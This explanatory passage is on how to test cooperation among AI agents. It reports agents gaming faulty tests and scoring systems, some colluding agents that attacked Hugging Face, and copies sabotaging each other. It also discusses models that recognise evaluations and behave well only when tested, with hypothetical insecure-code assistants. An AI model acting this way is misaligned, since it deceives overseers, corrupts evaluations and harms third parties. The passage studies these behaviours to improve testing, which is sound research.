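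When the researchers raised the chance of future rounds from 70% to 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score under simple reputation fell from 0.54 to 0.32, even though a greater chance of future rounds should make a good reputation more valuable. Emanuel Tewolde, who led the study, suggests in a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation that results depend on how easily agents can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas with reputation an agent has to interpret a history, predict from it what the partner will do, and choose a response. That would also explain why the detailed records did worse than the simple ones, despite their stronger theoretical guarantee.

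Mediation and contracts also meant that one player's good proposal could benefit everyone. In most game settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90% of the time. The weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still lost some of the benefit because they often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

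The averages also don't show how unevenly the agents benefited from cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. These estimates are very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A tester should record the payments between agents as well as the group's total, because a contract can get everyone to cooperate and still leave one signatory worse off than if everyone had defected.

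### When successful strategies spread

CoopEval's first results describe a population in which all six models are equally common. In a real market, owners would probably switch to whichever agents earned the most. To imitate this, the researchers started with equal shares and updated them 1,000 times:

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × average payoff against the current population)

With no mechanism, this lowered the score from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost ground to those that exploited it. With a mechanism, the score rose to 0.992 for repetition, 0.999 for contracts and 1.000 for mediation. The researchers couldn't run the same calculation for reputation, where an agent's results depend on a series of partners.

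Repetition can reverse which strategy spreads. If half of a population always defects and the other half always cooperates, a cooperator averages 1.5 points in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a defector averages 3, so defectors spread. The result changes if pairs play repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and the cooperators become retaliators, who cooperate until their partner defects and then defect in every later round. On average, two retaliators earn 15 points each, two defectors earn 5 each, and when a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator earns 4 and the defector 9. Across the population, retaliators average 9.5 points and defectors 7, so cooperation spreads.

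However, with these numbers, retaliators spread only if they start as more than one seventh of the population. Below that, they meet each other too rarely to make up for their losses to defectors. CoopEval always began with equal shares, so it doesn't show whether a few cooperative agents could take over a market full of defectors.

Some models also did well only because others were easy to exploit. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start but the second-lowest at the end, after the population had changed. A tester who ranked the models only at the start would have recommended Qwen3-30B, even though it later did poorly.

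The procedure changes only how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn anything new, and no new agent enters with a strategy designed to abuse the contracts. Tewolde is studying whether cooperation survives stronger agents, whether it leaves weaker agents open to exploitation, and whether the same mechanisms would help agents collude against outsiders.

### Particular versions and their results

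Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested particular versions of each mechanism, so its results shouldn't be generalized to all forms of repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts. The success of contracts and mediation may depend on the vote that picked a single proposal. If agents had faced several similar mediators at once, they might have delegated to different ones. Reputation may have worked less well because the agents saw raw histories and had no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. A version that gave every agent the four-step procedure above, or just showed them the labels, might do much better.

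*GT-HarmBench* shows how much the version of a mechanism can matter. It added five mechanisms to its scenarios and tested them on six models, which scored 62% without them. The mediator raised that score by 31 percentage points, the most of the five, while contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts ranked first in CoopEval, but the two studies define contracts and mediators differently. In GT-HarmBench, a contract binds players to particular actions, and payments between players are a separate mechanism. Its mediator gives each player a private recommendation, which the player can ignore.

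In theory, such a recommendation can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither can a promise. Models that follow it anyway may just be doing what they are told. This is useful while it lasts, but it gives no reason to expect that agents that have learned to pursue their own payoffs will also follow the recommendation.

Mechanisms can also do harm in some games. In GT-HarmBench's Chicken scenarios, both players crashed in 6% of games with no mechanism, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often drove straight on when told in the prompt that the other driver would swerve. An assurance that the other side will cooperate helps in a Stag Hunt, where it removes the only reason to defect, but it makes defecting more attractive in Chicken.

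### Cooperation by similarity

Agents that run on the same or similar models might not need contracts or mediators to cooperate. Each agent could treat its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, although this reasoning, described earlier, is disputed.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, worked out how similar the agents would have to be. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other would switch along with it with probability b, defecting yields 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise:

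b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Cooperating yields 3, so it is at least as good as defecting when b is 1/2 or more. Repetition has the same threshold, but here the deterrent is the partner's simultaneous defection rather than later punishment.

In August 2026 the researchers published tests of nine models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with a reported similarity between the players of 0 to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, and never at 100%. GPT-4o mostly chose at random. In their written reasoning, the models rarely mentioned the good of the group and mostly presented cooperation as the best way to raise their own score.

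What the score measured made little difference to how the models played. In a second experiment, the prompt described the score as a measure of how alike the two agents were on one of ten tests, such as moral choices, personality questions or difficult exam questions. Two of the ten were random die rolls and coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will play. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the random score rose. It had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B, but even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of games when it reached 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

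The agents also overestimated how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models' answers differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation. The average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2. When the models instead rated their similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

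In the Prisoner's Dilemma, similarity based on moral choices scored about 0.73 on CoopEval's scale in Kundu and colleagues' study. That would rank it fourth, behind contracts (0.84), mediation (0.83) and repetition (0.77) but well ahead of reputation. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different models. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity based on moral or personality tests as the second most effective mechanism so far, just ahead of mediation, but they compare their Prisoner's Dilemma results with CoopEval's averages over four games. Similarity did much less for cooperation in the public goods game, where an agent has more than one partner.

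An agent that cooperates whenever it sees a high similarity score is easy to exploit, since a partner could invent a score and then defect. Before relying on similarity scores, a tester should include random ones, as this study did, and check that the agents ignore them.

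## Checking whether a game result holds outside the game

Some models in the similarity study cooperated because the prompt contained a high random number. If a detail like that can change an agent's choice, a tester can't assume that the agent will behave the same way outside the game. Tilli gives several reasons for doubt in her proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and would rather test agents' properties one at a time. The models' training data probably included descriptions of the famous games, and their choices depend heavily on the story around the payoffs. Agents that are bad at pursuing goals can look cooperative, and models may act differently when they recognise a test. She adds that simple games are too unlike real settings, while in complex games it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that reasons well.

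### Famous games in the training data

Textbooks usually print the Prisoner's Dilemma with its answer. An agent that has memorised the answer will defect in the test, so the test reveals little about how it would handle an unfamiliar conflict. Tilli states this as an expectation and cites no direct test of it.

A tester can check for memorised answers by changing the payoffs so that the famous answer is wrong. In the version used so far, the tester can do this by raising both the payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, and the payoff for cooperating alone, from 0 to 2.

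| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by cooperating whatever Column does (6 against 5, and 2 against 1). If an agent still defects and explains that defecting is always better, it is probably repeating what it learned about the original game. The tester has to run the original game as well, because an agent that always cooperates would pass the altered version without reading the payoffs.

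Models' training data includes game variants too, so passing a test on a variant doesn't rule out memorization. It also doesn't show how the agent would act without a table of payoffs. A new game that the tester keeps private protects better against memorization, but it has no earlier results for comparison.

### Payoffs and stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared how much a game's payoffs and its story influence a model's choices. Earlier research had found that people choose differently when the same game is described as a Wall Street venture rather than a community project. GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old, adjusted their choices to both the payoffs and the story.

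Stories still affect newer models. In GT-HarmBench, these models defected far more often when the Prisoner's Dilemma had no story. A single sentence in the instructions can also change behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a rule against cheating. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents given the sentence worked alone, while the others worked in teams. But in another of Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents working alone without the sentence cheated, so the sentence probably explains most of the difference.

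The effect of a prompt's wording can vary from game to game, so the tester has to measure it for each one. A more aggressive prompt tripled one model's wins at Diplomacy, while instructions to bargain hard made little difference in Project Deal.

A small test can do this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent plays against a retaliator, which never cooperates again after a defection. The tester tells the agent this rule, and that there is a 60% chance of another round each time. There are two payoff scales. Betraying a cooperator pays 5 on the first and 9 on the second, and the other payoffs are those of the original game. The agent can expect these totals:

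cooperate throughout: 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5

defect now, when betrayal pays 5: 5 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5

defect now, when betrayal pays 9: 9 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5

An agent that follows the payoffs cooperates on the first scale and defects on the second. The tester puts each scale into four stories and records the agent's first move. The table shows three possible patterns, listing the move at 5 before the move at 9.

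| Story | Follows the payoffs | Follows the story | Follows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours share a well | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| Rival firms share test data | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect | Defect, defect |
| Two states limit their weapons | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, defect |
| Two software agents share a server | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect |

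An agent that makes the same move in all eight cells follows neither. It may be generous or repeating a memorised answer.

Real agents will rarely give such clean patterns, so the tester should repeat each cell. With 50 games per cell, or 400 in all, the margin of error for the difference in cooperation between the two scales is at most about 10 percentage points. For the difference between two stories on one scale, the margin is about 20 points, so the test would detect only large differences between stories.

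Four stories also can't represent every situation an agent might work in. An agent isn't always wrong to let the story affect its choices, since its owner may want it to be more careful with weapons than with a well, even if the points are the same. If the tester wants to know only whether the agent can read the payoffs, the prompt should say that only the points count.

### Weak play that looks like goodwill

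In 2025, Tilli considered language model agents not very strategic or goal-oriented. Their "cooperation" might therefore be unintentional, and a tester could mistake it for a sign of safety in agents that would stop cooperating as soon as they got better at pursuing goals.

This objection largely no longer applies to stronger models in small games with stated payoffs. In CoopEval, recent models defected, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Its cooperation may have been the kind that Tilli warned about.

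The objection still applies to many models on harder tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Its reports contradicted the others often enough to expose it, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

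In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that showed it was wrong was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so most of these models could solve the problem but couldn't combine what they knew. Weak skill can be mistaken for ill will as well as for goodwill. In such a group, an agent that keeps a decisive fact to itself may look selfish when it has simply failed to see that the fact matters.

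To check whether an agent cooperates by choice or because it lacks the skill to exploit its partner, the tester can tell it to maximise its own payoff. The same check would help explain GPT-5.2's generous bargaining. If the agent then exploits its partner, its earlier restraint wasn't due to incompetence. In the repeated dilemma above, the tester can also ask the agent to calculate the totals before it moves. If it correctly gets 7.5 and 10.5 and still cooperates, it has knowingly given up 3 points. These checks apply only to the game being tested. An agent that can work out a two-player dilemma may still be unable to work out a market with ten sellers. A poor result may mean that the agent lacks skill or that it is holding back.

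### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is the hardest of these problems to rule out. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement, in 2025. Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

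Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts, many of them newer, and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. In one comparison, all the models judged conversations with Claude more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models, so taking all the real examples from Claude would make the tests look easier to spot.

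A tester can apply the same method to a game by mixing its transcripts with real negotiations and asking the model to sort them. The model may recognise more when asked than it notices while playing, and the method assumes that it answers honestly. Searching the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is a poor substitute. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

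Even a large test could be worthless if the AI recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant does this at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the assistant is safe. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test can behave well in all of them and misbehave later. In that case, passing is no evidence that the assistant is safe, and the chance that it is misaligned is still 50%.

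If an assistant recognises only 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, its rate of misbehaviour during testing falls from 1% to 0.2%. It then has a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it does, the chance that it is misaligned is about 12%. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps its promises in 1,000 bargaining games.

An agent can behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers removed digital organisms that replicated too quickly in test episodes. The surviving organisms evolved to replicate slowly during tests and quickly everywhere else.

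Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. In a cooperation game, an agent might defect to show that it can find the equilibrium if it thinks the researchers are testing its mathematics, but cooperate if it thinks they are testing its kindness. The tester should therefore find out what the agent believes the game is for, as well as whether it suspects that it is in one.

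A blogger's quick experiment suggests an easy check, which is to tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with OpenAI's result. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

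In a game, the tester would compare an ordinary version with one that includes such a line. If the agent's behavior changes a lot, the ordinary result depends on what the agent believes about its situation. If the behavior stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not care whether it is in a test, or may have assumed from the start that it was.

### Groups of Claude agents at work

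The best check is to compare how agents behave in games with how they behave in real or realistic work. Anthropic did some of this in August 2026. In one experiment, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game together. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared program and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that shared files and still finished their work.

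Some of this was predictable from coordination games. Self-play agents in Overcooked also got in each other's way although they wanted the same result, and copies of a model tend to pick the same action when they need to pick different ones. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. But most such games score finished work, and by that measure Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would have looked like good teammates even though their agents barely worked together.

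In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. This is the same problem as the shared lake, so a resource game could have predicted it.

The collusion experiment was itself a game, in which three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise profit. The sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's public prices to the penny when they had no channel. This agrees with the earlier pricing studies but adds no evidence about real markets.

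The sabotage experiment was closer to real work. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The stronger models often won by force first and made peace afterwards, so they weren't simply more peaceful.

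Someone using the game of Chicken as a model would have predicted that agents with incompatible goals can do a lot of damage when neither gives way. But players in Chicken normally know who they are facing and what the other side wants. Here, much of the conflict arose because agents didn't realise the others were also following instructions, a mistake they couldn't make in a game where everyone's payoffs are stated.

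Some Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to test which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. This would count as successful cooperation in a group score, even though two of the three agents had dropped what their user asked for.

In a separate 2026 study of simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that groups of agents chose less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. He notes that the reports companies publish with new models contain almost no tests of groups, apart from the vending-machine market and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

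### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to work separately. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then worked together to fool the scoring system, which led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

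Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after other agents urged it to go ahead, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, came under pressure to keep its commitment, and apparently went through with it. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment prepared its own, but decided the likely benefit was too small and removed it minutes before submitting its work.

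Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Results from public goods games with bare payoffs would have suggested the opposite, since recent models mostly keep their points in those games. But the agents' sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.05 expected passes and the group gains 1. It would volunteer if it cared about another agent's success at least a twentieth as much as its own. If its chance of passing were 80%, it would have to care at least four-fifths as much. A tester could build a game that varies the agent's own chance of success and records when it stops volunteering.

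*AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reported three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may give in to pressure because companies train them to be agreeable, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The third is plausible here because Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role. A game could test this by having a coordinator, an equal and a stranger each make the same request.

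The evidence has limits. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts and don't say how many agents made such sacrifices.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid's experiments on cheating are more controlled. They involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which the rules forbade.

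When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where one agent always cheated and nothing was marked as accepted, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%.

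Cheating did not always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that model rankings may depend on the setting, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

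This result might be guessed from Melting Pot's visitor mode, where an agent has to fit in with a group, but not from a payoff table, because a teammate's cheating doesn't change what the agent itself gains by cheating. The record of teammates' work gave agents a sign that the system tolerated cheating and an example of how to do it. Vaid's experiments suggest that both mattered. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance (68% against 96%). Lone agents that saw a working cheat with no author or label cheated in 12 of 60 cases, up from 4 of 60.

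A repeated dilemma could isolate the first of these influences, because every player already knows how to defect. The tester would show some agents a record of earlier games in which a player broke an agreement and the result was marked as accepted. Others would see the same record with the result marked as rejected, and the rest would see an empty record. If the payoffs stayed the same and agents who saw the accepted result broke their own agreements more often, the approval would be the likely cause.
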